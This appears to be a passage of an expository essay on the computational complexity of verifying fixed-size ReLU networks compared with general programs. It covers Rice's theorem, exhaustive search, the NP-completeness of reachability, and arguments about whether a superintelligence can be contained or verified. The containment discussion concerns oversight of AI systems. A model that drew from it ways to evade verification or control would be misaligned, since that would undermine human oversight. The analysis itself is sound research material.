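# The computational complexity of analysing fixed-size neural networks compared with general-purpose programs

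## Programs, neural networks and what it means to analyse them

A neural network is a restricted kind of computer program. It takes in a list of numbers, puts them through a fixed sequence of multiplications, additions and simple comparisons, and returns another list of numbers. This computation, called a forward pass, always finishes, and anyone who knows the network's size can work out beforehand how many steps it will take. Other programs can contain loops that never end, and in 1936 the mathematician Alan Turing proved that no general method can tell which programs will eventually stop. There is also no general method for answering many other questions about how programs behave. This section asks whether the guarantee that a forward pass will finish makes networks easier to analyse.

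An engineer who lets a neural network steer a car would like a guarantee that no camera image within some range leads to a dangerous command, but tests cover only the images somebody thought to try. Sälzer and Lange (2022), in *Reachability in Simple Neural Networks*, cite autonomous driving as a case where such safeguards are indispensable. Deciding whether a property holds for every allowed input is called verification, and most of what follows concerns how hard it is.

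### Programs with no bound

Here, a general-purpose program means a program written in a language that can express any computation, with no limit on running time or memory fixed in advance. Python and C qualify if we ignore the memory limits of real computers. To prove things about all such programs, theorists replace them with a much simpler device of equal power, the Turing machine. It has an endless tape divided into cells, a head that sits over one cell, and a finite table of rules. Each cell holds one symbol. At each step, the machine reads the symbol under the head, looks up the rule for that symbol and its own current state, writes a symbol, moves one cell left or right and enters a new state. It halts when no rule applies, but there is no limit on the number of steps it can take or the amount of tape it can use.

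The logician Alonzo Church gave these machines their name in a 1937 review of Turing's paper, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Turing Machines* recounts. Turing had devised them for a problem in the foundations of mathematics. David Hilbert had asked for a procedure that would determine whether any given statement of first-order logic is valid. First-order logic is a formal language that can express most of mathematics, and the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computability and Complexity* defines a valid statement as one that is true in every appropriate structure. Turing showed that there is no such procedure. His proof concerns Turing machines, so extending it to everything that people would call an algorithm requires Turing's thesis, which states that some Turing machine can calculate whatever a mechanical, step-by-step procedure can. Tamburrini (1998), in *Turing machines*,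 points out that the whole significance of the impossibility results depends on this thesis.

The best known of those results concerns the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program will ever stop on a given input. Suppose some program H always answered correctly. Then one could write a program D that takes the text of any program p and uses H to find out whether p stops when it receives its own text as input. D then does the opposite, looping for ever if p would stop and stopping if p would run for ever. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it ran for ever. This is a contradiction, so H cannot exist. The halting problem is therefore undecidable, meaning that no algorithm answers it correctly on every instance.

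In his 1951 doctoral dissertation, Henry Gordon Rice extended this from halting to nearly everything one might want to know about a program's behaviour. A property of programs is an input-output property if it depends only on which outputs the program gives for which inputs, and it is non-trivial if some programs have it and others lack it. Rice proved that every non-trivial input-output property is undecidable, a result known as Rice's theorem. Examples of such properties are "returns 0 on every input", "never prints the password" and "computes the same function as this other program".

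The proof shows that an algorithm for deciding any non-trivial input-output property could also decide whether a program halts, which no algorithm can do. We can assume that a program that loops forever on every input lacks the property, because if it has the property, the same argument works for the opposite property. Since the property is non-trivial, some other program g has it. To find out whether a program a stops on an input i, we build a program t that, on any input x, first runs a on i, discards the result, and then runs g on x and returns its output. If a stops on i, t behaves exactly like g and has the property. If a never stops on i, t loops forever on every input and lacks the property. An algorithm that decides the property would therefore decide whether a stops on i, given only the text of t.

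Rice's theorem is easy to overstate. It applies only to what a program computes, not to how the program computes it. For example, whether a program stops within five steps on the input 0 is decidable, because one can run it for five steps and check. The theorem also concerns all programs in a general-purpose language, so it does not by itself imply that a narrower class, such as programs with a fixed running time, cannot be analysed. Finally, it rules out only an algorithm that always gives an answer and is always right. It still allows a tool that handles many programs and gives up on the rest, or a search that may find a bug but never stops if there is none.

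### A forward pass, with numbers

The networks in most of the theoretical work are ReLU networks. (ReLU stands for "rectified linear unit".) Such a network consists of layers of units. A unit with inputs x₁ to xₙ computes

h = max(0, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ + b),

where the weights w₁ to wₙ and the constant b, the bias, are numbers that training has set. The outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next. In the last layer the units usually leave out the max and pass on the weighted sum as it stands. Sälzer and Lange take the weights and biases to be rational numbers, which matters later because an algorithm needs to be able to write them down.

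Here is a network with two inputs, two hidden units and one output:

h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)

h₂ = max(0, x₁ + x₂ − 1)

y = h₁ − 2h₂

For the input x₁ = 0.5, x₂ = 0.25, the first hidden unit outputs max(0, 0.75) = 0.75, the second outputs max(0, −0.25) = 0, and y is 0.75. For x₁ = x₂ = 1, the hidden units output 2 and 1, and y is 0. For every input, the forward pass takes six multiplications, six additions and two comparisons with zero, counting the multiplications by 1 and the additions of 0.

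A unit is on (or active) when the sum inside its max is at least zero, and off otherwise. The activation pattern for an input lists which units are on and which are off. It was (on, off) for the first input above and (on, on) for the second. Once the pattern is known, every max disappears and the network becomes a linear formula. If s = x₁ + x₂, the output is s for the pattern (on, off) and s − 2(s − 1) = 2 − s for (on, on).

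This is enough to verify a safety property. Suppose both inputs lie between 0 and 1, and an output of 1.1 or more is unsafe. Reachability is the question of whether some allowed input produces an output in a given set, and verification succeeds when the unsafe set is unreachable. For these inputs, s runs from 0 to 2, so the first unit is always on and two patterns occur. The output is s when s is below 1 and 2 − s otherwise, so it never exceeds 1 and the property holds.

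A quicker but less precise method tracks only the range of each unit. Since h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ lies between 0 and 1, y must lie between −2 and 2. These bounds are correct, but they can't rule out an output of 1.1 because the method doesn't account for how the two hidden units vary together. A verifier is sound if it never certifies a false property and complete if it certifies every true one. Tracking ranges is sound but incomplete. Checking every activation pattern is both sound and complete, but a network with k hidden ReLU units has up to 2ᵏ patterns, which at k = 300 is more than the number of atoms in the observable universe. For general-purpose programs, Rice's theorem implies that no verifier for a non-trivial input-output property can be sound, complete and certain to stop.

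A language model writes text by running a forward pass to get one token (a word or part of a word), adding the token to its input, and running another pass. This makes it an iterated network, a system that feeds its output back into itself. A bound on the computation in each pass therefore does not limit the number of passes.

### Circuits, the common form

Networks and programs are easier to compare when both are written in the same notation, usually as Boolean circuits. A Boolean circuit is a collection of gates connected by wires that never form a cycle. Each gate computes AND, OR or NOT of one or two bits and is evaluated once. The size of the circuit is its number of gates.

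Any program without loops can be converted into a circuit if its variables have a fixed number of bits. Additions and comparisons become small blocks of gates, and a line such as "if c then a, else b" becomes (c AND a) OR (NOT c AND b), applied to each bit. A loop that runs a known number of times can be written out round by round. A Turing machine with a time limit can also be converted. In T steps it reaches at most T cells of its tape, and each cell's next state depends only on that cell and its neighbours, so on the order of T² gates can reproduce the run.

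Neural networks can also be written as circuits, because computers store their numbers in rounded form, for example with 8 or 16 bits each. Multiplying two b-bit numbers by the school method takes on the order of b² gates, and adding them takes on the order of b. The max takes very few gates, because the circuit only has to set all the other bits to 0 when the sign bit marks the sum as negative. A rounded network with a million 8-bit weights becomes a circuit of very roughly 64 million gates. With inputs restricted to 0 and 1, the small network above computes the same function as a familiar circuit, "exactly one of the two", as checking the four cases shows.

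A program with a time limit and a network with rounded values are the same kind of object. If networks are easier to analyse than general-purpose programs, the time limit must be the reason, unless someone shows that trained weights have additional structure that makes analysis easier. Networks with unrounded values differ slightly, and some results about them require mathematics about real numbers instead of circuits.

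### How theorists measure difficulty

A decision problem is a yes-or-no question with a blank in it, such as "Does the circuit ___ output 1 on some input?" Filling the blank gives an instance. The size of an instance is the number of bits needed to write it down, which for a verification problem means the bits that describe the weights and the property. The number of possible inputs is vastly larger than this size. For example, a network that reads black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels has 784 input bits and about 10²³⁶ possible images. An algorithm that tries them all would always stop with the right answer, but it would take far too long to be practical.

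Complexity theory therefore looks at how the number of steps grows with the size n of the instance. Polynomial growth, such as n² or n³, counts as feasible, while exponential growth, such as 2ⁿ, does not. The rule is rough, since n¹⁰⁰ is also polynomial but quickly becomes impractical. It also doesn't apply to a single yes-or-no question about a single network, because either a program that always prints "yes" or one that always prints "no" will answer it correctly. When theorists call the verification of fixed-size networks hard, they mean that each network has a definite size, but that the problem is hard over an infinite family of networks as that size grows.

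Theorists compare the difficulty of problems using reductions. A reduction from problem A to problem B is a procedure that turns every instance of A into an instance of B with the same answer. The proof of Rice's theorem used a reduction to turn questions about halting into questions about some other property. In complexity theory the procedure must also run in polynomial time, so that a fast algorithm for B would yield a fast algorithm for A. B is then at least as hard as A. To show that verifying networks is hard, one must therefore translate a problem already known to be hard into a question about networks.

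A problem is complete for a class of problems if it belongs to the class and every other problem in the class reduces to it. The standard example is 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula like (p OR NOT q OR r) AND (NOT p OR q OR s) true. The formula can have any number of brackets, each containing three variables or negated variables. 3-SAT is complete for the class NP, as are tens of thousands of other problems, including reachability for ReLU networks.

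Completeness results describe worst-case difficulty. If NP-complete problems have no polynomial-time algorithm, then every fast algorithm for 3-SAT fails on some formulas, but those formulas may never arise in practice. The complexity theorist Lance Fortnow writes in *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that even if P ≠ NP, solvers could still work well on the problems people care about.

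### The classes

Later sections use eight classes. The examples below are about circuits where possible, since a circuit can stand for a rounded network.

| Class | What belongs to it | Example |
|---|---|---|
| P | Problems that an algorithm solves in polynomial time | Does this circuit output 1 on this particular input? |
| NP | Problems whose yes answers have short proofs that are quick to check | Does the circuit output 1 on some input? |
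| coNP | Problems whose no answers have such proofs | Does the circuit output 1 on every input? |
| Second level of the polynomial hierarchy | Problems of the form "is there an x such that for every y …" or "for every x, is there a y …", followed by a quick check | Can one set the first half of the inputs so that the circuit outputs 1 whatever the other half is? |
| PSPACE | Problems that an algorithm solves with polynomial memory, however long it takes | If the circuit's output keeps going back in as its next input, does a given output ever appear? |
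| NEXP | Problems whose yes answers have proofs of up to exponential length, which take exponential time to check | Can three colours suffice for an exponentially large map that a small circuit describes? |
| EXPSPACE | Problems that an algorithm solves with exponential memory | Does a given program halt without ever using more than 2ⁿ cells of memory? |
| Existential theory of the reals | Problems that reduce to solving polynomial equations and inequalities | Are there real numbers x and y with x² + y² = 3 and xy > 1? |

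Verification questions usually have the form of the coNP example, and reachability questions usually have the form of the NP example. They are the same question with yes and no swapped, which is why papers on neural networks switch freely between the two classes.

P lies inside both NP and coNP, which lie inside the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. That level lies inside PSPACE, PSPACE inside NEXP, and NEXP inside EXPSPACE. The existential theory of the reals sits between NP and PSPACE. Theorists can prove surprisingly little about the gaps between these classes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Computational Complexity Theory* notes that P is provably smaller than EXP, the class of problems solvable in exponential time. The proof adds a time limit to the halting argument. A program D runs any given program p on p's own text for 2ⁿ steps, where n is the length of the text,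 and then outputs the opposite of p's answer. D needs exponential time, and it disagrees with every polynomial-time program on some input (padding the text with blanks gives p time to finish if 2ⁿ steps would otherwise be too few). EXP lies inside NEXP, so P also differs from NEXP, and no problem that is complete for NEXP or EXPSPACE has a polynomial-time algorithm.

Nobody has such a proof for the classes from NP up to PSPACE. Calling an NP-complete or coNP-complete problem intractable assumes that P ≠ NP. Most computer scientists believe this, as Basu and Sabin (2026) reported for the news site Axios in *Rumors swirl that AI models have already cracked math secrets too dangerous*. The question was still open in early December 2026, after a year in which AI systems had settled many problems of comparable fame. Experts disagree about how long it will remain open. In *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY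 SHIT HOLY SHIT*, Aaronson (2026) wrote on 25 November that he felt for the first time that a proof of P ≠ NP was not far off. Fortnow, writing in Computational Complexity on 3 December, was just as sure that P ≠ NP but did not expect to see a proof in his lifetime, from a human or a machine.

In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each published a proof of VP ≠ VNP, an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP that is easily confused with it. VP ≠ VNP concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of applying AND, OR and NOT. The Anthropic proof shows that such circuits need more than polynomial size to compute the permanent, a formula that differs from the determinant of a matrix only in its signs. Fortnow explained in *VP ≠ VNP* (Computational Complexity, 2026) that this leaves P versus NP open because algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. His example compares how hard the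 two kinds of circuit are to analyse. Deciding whether an AND-OR circuit only two layers deep ever outputs 1 is NP-complete, whereas a fast randomised test can tell whether an algebraic circuit of polynomial size and degree computes anything other than zero.

The other result, which OpenAI proved in October 2026, is that the exponential-time hypothesis is false. Many papers had relied on this conjecture, which is stronger than P ≠ NP and states that 3-SAT with n variables takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps for some constant c above zero. According to Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026), the new algorithm reduces the exponent from a multiple of n to a multiple of n·log log n/√(log n), which makes the running time less than exponential but still far from polynomial. NP-completeness results are unaffected. Lower bounds that relied on the hypothesis, whether for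 networks or anything else, are now unsupported, though some may still be true.

Opinions differ on how this applies to networks. Some hold that the bound on a forward pass removes the impossibility that Rice proved for programs. Others reply that the bound only makes analysis intractable instead of impossible. A third view is that worst-case results have little bearing on networks in use, and a fourth is that learned weights can encode behaviour that no efficient analysis can detect, whether or not the forward pass is bounded. People who hold these views disagree about whether deployed systems are bounded, whether white-box analysis, which reads the weights, reveals more than black-box analysis, which only runs the network on chosen inputs, and whether trained networks resemble the hard cases constructed in the proofs.

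## The view that bounded networks escape the impossibility results

The simplest response to Rice's theorem is that it does not apply to fixed-size neural networks. A forward pass always stops, and at finite numerical precision a network has only finitely many possible inputs. An algorithm can therefore run the network on every input and check whether each output satisfies the property. This procedure is sound, complete and certain to stop, for any network and any input-output property that a computer can check one case at a time. The same method can determine whether two networks compute the same function, which no algorithm can do for general-purpose programs.

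The proof of Rice's theorem fails for networks of fixed size. It builds a program that first runs an arbitrary program a on an input i, so the new program's behaviour depends on whether a ever stops. A fixed-size network can simulate a for only a limited number of steps because it has a limited number of layers. A perfect verifier for such networks would therefore reveal only whether a stops within that limit, which anyone can find out by running a for that many steps.

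### The containment argument

People have mostly put this view forward in reply to claims that nobody could ever verify an advanced AI system. The best-known of these claims concerns superintelligence, meaning an agent far more intelligent than any human. In *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained*, Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues (2021) imagined a function Harm(R, D) that decides whether running program R on input D will harm humans, and a second function that blocks the run if it will. They then wrote a program called HaltHarm, which takes a Turing machine T and an input I, runs T on I, and then harms people. The run of T is isolated from the world and hurts nobody, so HaltHarm does harm if and only if T halts on I. A Harm function that was always right would therefore solve the halting problem, so it cannot exist.

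The proof is correct, and it is close to a special case of Rice's theorem. It shows that no algorithm can sort all programs into harmful and harmless ones. To extend this result to a single superintelligent machine, the paper assumes that the machine can simulate any Turing machine and that its input, the state of the world, may contain anything a Turing machine could take as input. This assumption fills a gap in the argument, because a question about one program can be undecidable if the program accepts unlimited inputs. A Python interpreter is one program, yet no algorithm can decide for every script whether the interpreter will finish running it.

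The argument, though, requires a machine that not only can simulate any program but would actually run whatever program its surroundings supplied, for as long as that took, and then do harm.

Alfonseca and colleagues considered restricting the class of programs but rejected the idea. They wrote that formal verification works only for highly restricted programs and inputs. A superintelligence, they argued, would have to be written in a Turing-complete language (one that can express any computation) and take in the state of the world to help with problems like epidemics and climate change. The point about languages is weak, because programmers write most neural networks in Python, which is Turing-complete, and the forward pass still stops. The point about inputs is better, since exhaustive search requires a limit on input length.

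The claim also became weaker between versions. *Superintelligence cannot be contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2016) called containment impossible in principle. The 2021 version says this only of "total containment" and allows that approximate methods might make the error rate arbitrarily small, though not zero.

A blog post, *The hard problem of hard alignment* (2023), adapts the argument to language models. It supposes that an oracle can tell whether a given model will ever advocate violence. It describes a model that simulates a Turing machine, prints a harmless sentence for each step, and advocates violence if the machine halts. This works only if the model can keep printing forever. If its output stops after N tokens and any random choices are fixed in advance, anyone can answer the question for a given prompt by running the model and reading its output. The argument still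 appears in *Neurodivergent influenceability in agentic AI as a contingent solution* (April 2026), which uses the theorems of Gödel and Turing to argue that any sufficiently expressive AI system will behave in undecidable ways, but a single forward pass with a fixed input size is not expressive in that sense.

### One program, all programs and some programs

The Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER), at the University of Cambridge, answered the containment paper within weeks. Its *Response to 'Superintelligence cannot be contained'* (2021) gives the example of a program that prints "I am not dangerous" and stops. This program's behaviour is easy to predict, even though no procedure can predict what every program does. Similarly, Pythagoras' theorem has a proof, even though no procedure can prove or refute every mathematical statement. CSER also rejected the assumption about simulation,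 arguing that engineers could design an AI that does not execute arbitrary subroutines. A person with pencil and paper could in principle carry out any program, but people have reasons for choosing which ones they carry out.

Rice's theorem rules out a single method for all programs but leaves open a proof about one program. Such a proof may not exist, however. For example, a program could search through every proof from the standard axioms of set theory and stop if it finds a contradiction. Most mathematicians expect this program to run for ever, but by Gödel's second incompleteness theorem, if the axioms are consistent, there is no proof from them that it will. An engineer trying to prove that one general-purpose program is safe may likewise be looking for a proof that does not exist.

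The other argument is that the theorem does not apply to restricted classes of programs, and this argument establishes much more about networks. Exhaustive search works for every network with rounded inputs, and if a property holds, the record of the search proves it.

Guaranteeing that a program halts, however, is not enough to make its input-output properties decidable. In the replies to a forum post called *Rice's Theorem says that AIs can't determine much*, one commenter pointed to Coq and Idris, programming languages whose type systems can provide this guarantee. Take any program a and input i, and write a program t that receives a number n, runs a on i for n steps, and outputs 1 if a has stopped by then and 0 if it hasn't. The program t stops on every input, but it outputs 0 on every input exactly when a never stops on i. So no algorithm can decide "always outputs 0", even for programs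 that are certain to stop. Such properties are decidable for bounded networks because the networks always stop and also have finitely many inputs. For ReLU networks with unrounded inputs, they are decidable because the number of activation patterns is finite.

### Machines that halt

The most developed version of this view is in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment* (Melo, Máximo and colleagues, 2025; posted in 2024 as *On the Undecidability of Artificial Intelligence Alignment*). The paper assumes a computable judge, a function that takes an input and an output and returns true if the output is acceptable. It calls an AI aligned if the judge returns true for the AI's output on every input. Rice's theorem makes alignment in this sense undecidable for arbitrary programs. But a feed-forward network with L input bits has only 2ᴸ possible inputs,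 so one can run the judge on all of them, which makes alignment "decidable, though intractable".

Because checking a finished network takes so much computation, the paper proposes building the guarantee in from the start. Designers would begin with a finite stock of components that provably have the desired property, and combine them only by operations that preserve it. This works well for stopping, since any finite stack of layers that stop will also stop. For other properties, the operations must be chosen more carefully. If two networks always output numbers between 0 and 1, so does their average, but their sum might not. The paper gives a modest example, a classifier that estimates the probability that an image shows a cat, with a final step that forces the estimate to lie between 0 and 1.

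Melo and colleagues also propose a filter that runs the judge on each output and replaces any rejected output with a fallback that the judge is known to accept. This guarantees that every final output passes the judge, and it needs only one run of the judge per forward pass, far less computation than checking 2ᴸ inputs. But the guarantee is only as good as the judge, and they say that defining the judge is the main difficulty in practice. Nobody knows how to write a judge for "does not harm the patient", though one for "between 0 and 1" takes one line of code. They compare their filter with Constitutional Classifiers, which are trained filters that block harmful text from a language model. These classifiers already run, but they come without a proof because they learned what to block from examples.

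Melo and colleagues go too far in claiming that once halting is decidable for a class of systems, other non-trivial properties such as alignment become decidable too. The program t above is a counterexample. The claim is true if the inputs have a fixed length, as in the paper's network example. Melo and colleagues also warn that putting a network in a loop can destroy the guarantee.

Gumbau Mezquita (2026), in *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic*, makes a different argument against the proposal. He accepts that exhaustive search settles the question for any one finite system. But an AI that rewrites itself could turn into many different systems, so he wants a guarantee that covers every finite configuration. He then cites Boris Trakhtenbrot's 1950 theorem that no algorithm can decide whether a sentence of first-order logic is true in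 all finite structures. The proof constructs, for each Turing machine M, a sentence that describes a complete, halting run of M as a grid of time steps and tape cells. Some finite grid fits this description if and only if M halts.

Suppose a recipe produces, for each number n, a network that simulates a program for n steps and gives an unsafe output if the program has stopped by then. Exhaustive search can check any one of these networks, but no algorithm can decide for every such recipe whether all its networks are safe. This result depends on n having no upper limit. A self-modifying system with a fixed amount of memory has finitely many configurations, so the question is decidable for that system. The undecidability result therefore matters for systems that can grow without limit, but not for the analysis of a single given network.

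### What exhaustive search costs

The table shows how long the search takes at a billion cases per second, which is an optimistic rate for all but tiny networks.

| What the search goes through | Number of cases | Time needed |
|---|---|---|
| Five sensor readings of 8 bits each | 2⁴⁰, about 10¹² | 18 minutes |
| Ten sensor readings of 8 bits each | 2⁸⁰, about 10²⁴ | 38 million years |
| Activation patterns of 300 ReLU units | up to 2³⁰⁰, about 2 × 10⁹⁰ | 6 × 10⁷³ years |
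| Images of 28 by 28 pixels with 256 grey levels | 256⁷⁸⁴, about 10¹⁸⁸⁸ | 10¹⁸⁷² years |
| Texts of 1,000 tokens from a vocabulary of 50,000 | 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰, about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹ | 10⁴⁶⁸² years |

Exhaustive search is therefore feasible for a small controller with a few coarse inputs. Each additional 8-bit reading multiplies the search time by 256, so faster computers cannot keep up for long. Lloyd, in *Computational capacity of the universe*, calculated from the laws of physics that the universe can have performed at most 10¹²⁰ elementary operations since it began. If each operation had checked one of the 28 by 28 pixel images in the table, which are about the size of a desktop icon, the search would have covered one part in 10¹⁷⁶⁸ of them.

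The figure for activation patterns is an upper limit, and the true number is sometimes far lower. In a network with one hidden layer, each unit switches on or off along a flat boundary in the space of inputs. With k units and d inputs, these boundaries divide the space into at most C(k, 0) + C(k, 1) + … + C(k, d) regions, where C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j things from k. For 300 units and two inputs, the limit is 45,151 regions, which a laptop can go through easily. With 784 inputs, all 2³⁰⁰ patterns can occur. Melo and colleagues recommend going through these regions instead of the individual inputs, which is good advice for networks with few inputs.

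Kurt Gödel described the same situation in a 1956 letter to John von Neumann, which Aaronson (2011) recounts in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*. No algorithm can decide whether a mathematical statement has a proof. If one asks only for a proof of at most n bits, the problem becomes decidable, because a computer can try all 2ⁿ strings. But at n = 1,000, the universe would decay long before the computer finished. Gödel saw that the bound left open the interesting question of whether some method is much faster than trying every string, which is now known as the P versus NP question.

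### Ordinary computers are finite too

If networks escape Rice's theorem because they are finite, so do nearly all programs on real computers. A laptop with 16 GiB of memory stores about 1.4 × 10¹¹ bits, so its memory has 2 to the power of 1.4 × 10¹¹ possible states. Aaronson notes that a machine with B bits of memory can run for at most 2ᴮ steps before it either halts or returns to an earlier state and loops forever. The halting problem for software on that laptop is therefore decidable, at least if the laptop has no disk and receives no outside input while it runs. One can run the program and count its steps, and if the count passes 2ᴮ, the program will never halt.

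By this standard, a web browser is as decidable as a neural network. Since nobody concludes from this that browsers are easy to verify, decidability is weak evidence that networks are.

Melo and colleagues anticipated the objection. They advise designers to keep the number of possibilities near 2⁸⁰, which they regard as tractable, and well away from the 2¹⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰⁰ states of a machine with a million bits. The limit is reasonable, since an exascale computer, at 10¹⁸ operations per second, would need about two weeks to count to 2⁸⁰. But it concerns computing time rather than decidability, and most networks exceed it, because an input of ten 8-bit grey pixels already has 2⁸⁰ possible values.

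A network and a browser still differ in how long a single run can take. A forward pass takes a known and usually short time, whereas a program with B bits of memory might run for close to 2ᴮ steps before it halts. The bound lets anyone who suspects that a particular input makes a network fail check by running it once, but it doesn't help them find that input.

### One network and a growing family

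Someone who holds the bounded view could answer that complexity theory doesn't address the analyst's problem either. Its theorems describe how the required computation grows with network size, but an analyst usually has one network of one size. This objection is logically sound, and Aaronson puts it first in his list of common criticisms of the field. A statement about growth need not imply anything about the sizes people care about. An exponential lower bound is consistent with a method that is quick for every network with fewer than a trillion weights and slow only for larger ones. A single yes-or-no question about one network can be answered by a program that just prints the correct word.

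For any yes-or-no question about one fixed network, there is a program that simply prints the correct word, but this doesn't help an analyst who doesn't know which word is correct. Stockmeyer and Meyer point out in *Cosmological Lower Bound on the Circuit Complexity of a Small Problem* that a machine can solve any finite problem quickly if its designer has built in a table of all the answers. Someone must first compute that table, and there must be room to store it. An analyst also wants a method that will work on later networks, so she has to solve a family of problems rather than a single one.

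Stockmeyer and Meyer went on to show that a finite problem can be infeasible even for short inputs. They studied a logical language for statements about whole numbers and finite sets of them, in which truth is decidable. They proved that any circuit that correctly sorts true from false statements of up to 610 characters needs more than 10¹²⁵ gates. Even with gates as small as protons, such a circuit would not fit in the observable universe. Their 1974 proof relies on the language's ability to describe enormous computations briefly. Network verification is in coNP, and no comparable bound was known for problems of that kind when the proof appeared in a journal in 2002. The best lower bounds for unrestricted circuits on NP problems were then about three times the length of the input. Proving that a particular 300-unit network is infeasible to verify would require far stronger techniques.

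Even undecidable problems can sometimes be solved at small sizes. A busy beaver is a Turing machine that leaves the most symbols on an initially blank tape among all n-state machines that eventually halt. No single algorithm can recognise busy beavers for every n, but Alfonseca and colleagues point out that there can still be a separate algorithm for each n, provided that the algorithms get more complex without limit. In 2021 they listed the five-state case as open, with a record-holder that runs for 47,176,870 steps and about 40 machines that nobody could settle. An online collaboration, the Busy Beaver Challenge, settled those machines in 2024 and proved that the record stands. The proof took years of work on individual machines and does not carry over to six states.

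Aaronson concludes that although hardness results describe growth rates rather than fixed sizes, this does not justify ignoring them whenever they are unwelcome. He thinks they are useful because anyone who expects a large network to be easy to verify must then give a reason that could turn out to be wrong, such as a structure in its weights that a faster method could exploit.

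## The view that a bound replaces impossible with intractable

Exhaustive search can verify any fixed-size network with rounded inputs, but for most networks it takes far too long. People who hold the second view accept that bounded networks are decidable, but argue that this changes little because no method faster than exhaustive search works on every network. Their main evidence is the theorem that reachability for ReLU networks is NP-complete, which makes verification coNP-complete. If P ≠ NP, any algorithm that gives the right answer for every network must take more than polynomial time on some of them.

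The first half of the proof shows that every yes answer can be checked quickly, which puts reachability in NP. The second half shows that a fast algorithm for reachability could also be used to quickly solve 3-SAT, the problem of deciding whether some choice of true and false for a formula's variables makes the formula true.

### Why reachability is in NP

Suppose some allowed input leads to an unsafe output, and someone wants to prove this to a colleague. The activation pattern is a better proof than the input itself because it takes just one bit per ReLU unit. Inputs to an unrounded network are real numbers, and the only unsafe ones might need an enormous number of digits.

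Given the pattern, the colleague can describe the network by linear constraints. If a unit is on, its weighted sum must be at least zero and its output equals that sum. If it is off, the sum must be at most zero and the output is zero. Linear inequalities also describe the allowed inputs and the unsafe outputs. Finding numbers that satisfy all these constraints is called linear programming, and it can be done in polynomial time. The colleague therefore solves one linear program to check whether any input with that pattern leads to an unsafe output.

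The two-unit network from the first section, y = h₁ − 2h₂, shows how this works. Let s = x₁ + x₂, and let outputs of 1.1 or more be unsafe. When both units are on, s is at least 1 and the output is 2 − s, which is unsafe only if s is at most 0.9. When only the first unit is on, s is at most 1 and the output is s, which is unsafe only if s is at least 1.1. When the first unit is off, s is at most 0 and the output cannot be positive. None of these linear programs has a solution, so the network is safe.

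The difficulty therefore comes from the on-off choices rather than the inputs. A network with a million inputs but only ten ReLU units has at most 1,024 patterns, and a computer can solve a linear program for each. Sälzer and Lange state the general result that reachability takes polynomial time if the number of ReLU units has a fixed limit.

### Turning a formula into a network

For the other half of the proof, Wurm (2026), in *Security Properties of Neural Networks as Decision Problems*, gives a compact way to turn any 3-SAT formula into a ReLU network. Take the formula

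(a OR b OR c) AND (NOT a OR NOT b OR c).

The network has one input for each variable, with 1 standing for true and 0 for false, although the inputs may be any real numbers. The first hidden layer computes two signals for each variable, and each signal takes two ReLU units. For a, the signals are

"a is true" = 2·max(0, a − ½) − 2·max(0, a − 1)

"a is false" = 2·max(0, ½ − a) − 2·max(0, −a)

The first signal is 0 until a reaches ½, then rises to 1 at a = 1 and stays there. The second is its mirror image, equal to 1 at a = 0 and to 0 from ½ upwards. The second hidden layer adds the three signals for each clause (each bracket of the formula) and caps the sum at 1. If the sum is s, the capped value is max(0, s) − max(0, s − 1), which takes two units per clause. The output unit adds the clause values. This makes 12 units for the variables, 4 for the clauses and 1 for the output, or 17 beyond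 the three inputs.

| Input (a, b, c) | Signals in the first clause | First clause | Signals in the second clause | Second clause | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 1, 0) | 1 + 1 + 0 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (1, 1, 1) | 1 + 1 + 1 | 1 | 0 + 0 + 1 | 1 | 2 |
| (½, ½, ½) | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 + 0 + 0 | 0 | 0 |
| (0.8, 0.3, 0.6) | 0.6 + 0 + 0.2 | 0.8 | 0 + 0.4 + 0.2 | 0.6 | 1.4 |

When the inputs are all 0 or 1, the output is the number of true clauses. The proof also has to show that no other real input can produce a higher output than the best of these. Wurm rounds each input to 1 if it is above ½ and to 0 otherwise. If a clause is false after rounding, all three of its signals were exactly 0 before rounding, so it added nothing to the output. Every other clause adds at most 1. The output for any real input is therefore at most the number of clauses that are true after rounding. The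 last row of the table rounds to (1, 0, 1), which makes both clauses true, and its output of 1.4 is below 2.

So the output can reach 2 if and only if some assignment makes the whole formula true. For a formula with n variables and m clauses, the network has 4n + 2m + 1 units beyond its inputs, so 1,000 variables and 4,000 clauses need only 12,001 units. Its output reaches m if the formula is satisfiable and never exceeds m − 1 if it isn't. A fast algorithm for reachability would therefore also solve 3-SAT quickly.

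### Repairs to the first proof

Guy Katz and colleagues published the first proof in 2017, in the paper that introduced the Reluplex verifier. Sälzer and Lange agreed in *Reachability Is NP-Complete Even for the Simplest Neural Networks* (2021) that the theorem was true, but found a gap in each half of the proof.

Katz and colleagues used the unsafe input itself as the short proof that reachability is in NP, but didn't show that a short enough input exists. Sälzer and Lange used the activation pattern as the proof instead. In the journal version a year later, they also supplied the step missing from the original argument. If a linear program with rational coefficients has a solution, it has one whose length is polynomial in the size of the program. So if a network has any unsafe input, it has one short enough to serve as the proof.

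The gap in the other half was more serious. Katz and colleagues' network had a component meant to admit only inputs close to 0 or 1. For a small number ε, it computed max(0, ε − x) + max(0, x − 1 + ε), and the specification required the result to lie between 0 and ε, but every x from 0 to 1 meets that requirement. If all the inputs are ½, every variable and every negated variable has the value ½, so every clause adds up to 1.5 and counts as true, even when the formula is unsatisfiable. Sälzer and Lange instead used max(0, ½ − x) + max(0, x − ½) − ½, which equals 0 only at x = 0 and x = 1. Katz and colleagues fixed the problem slightly differently in a later version of their paper.

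### Shallow, narrow and low-precision networks

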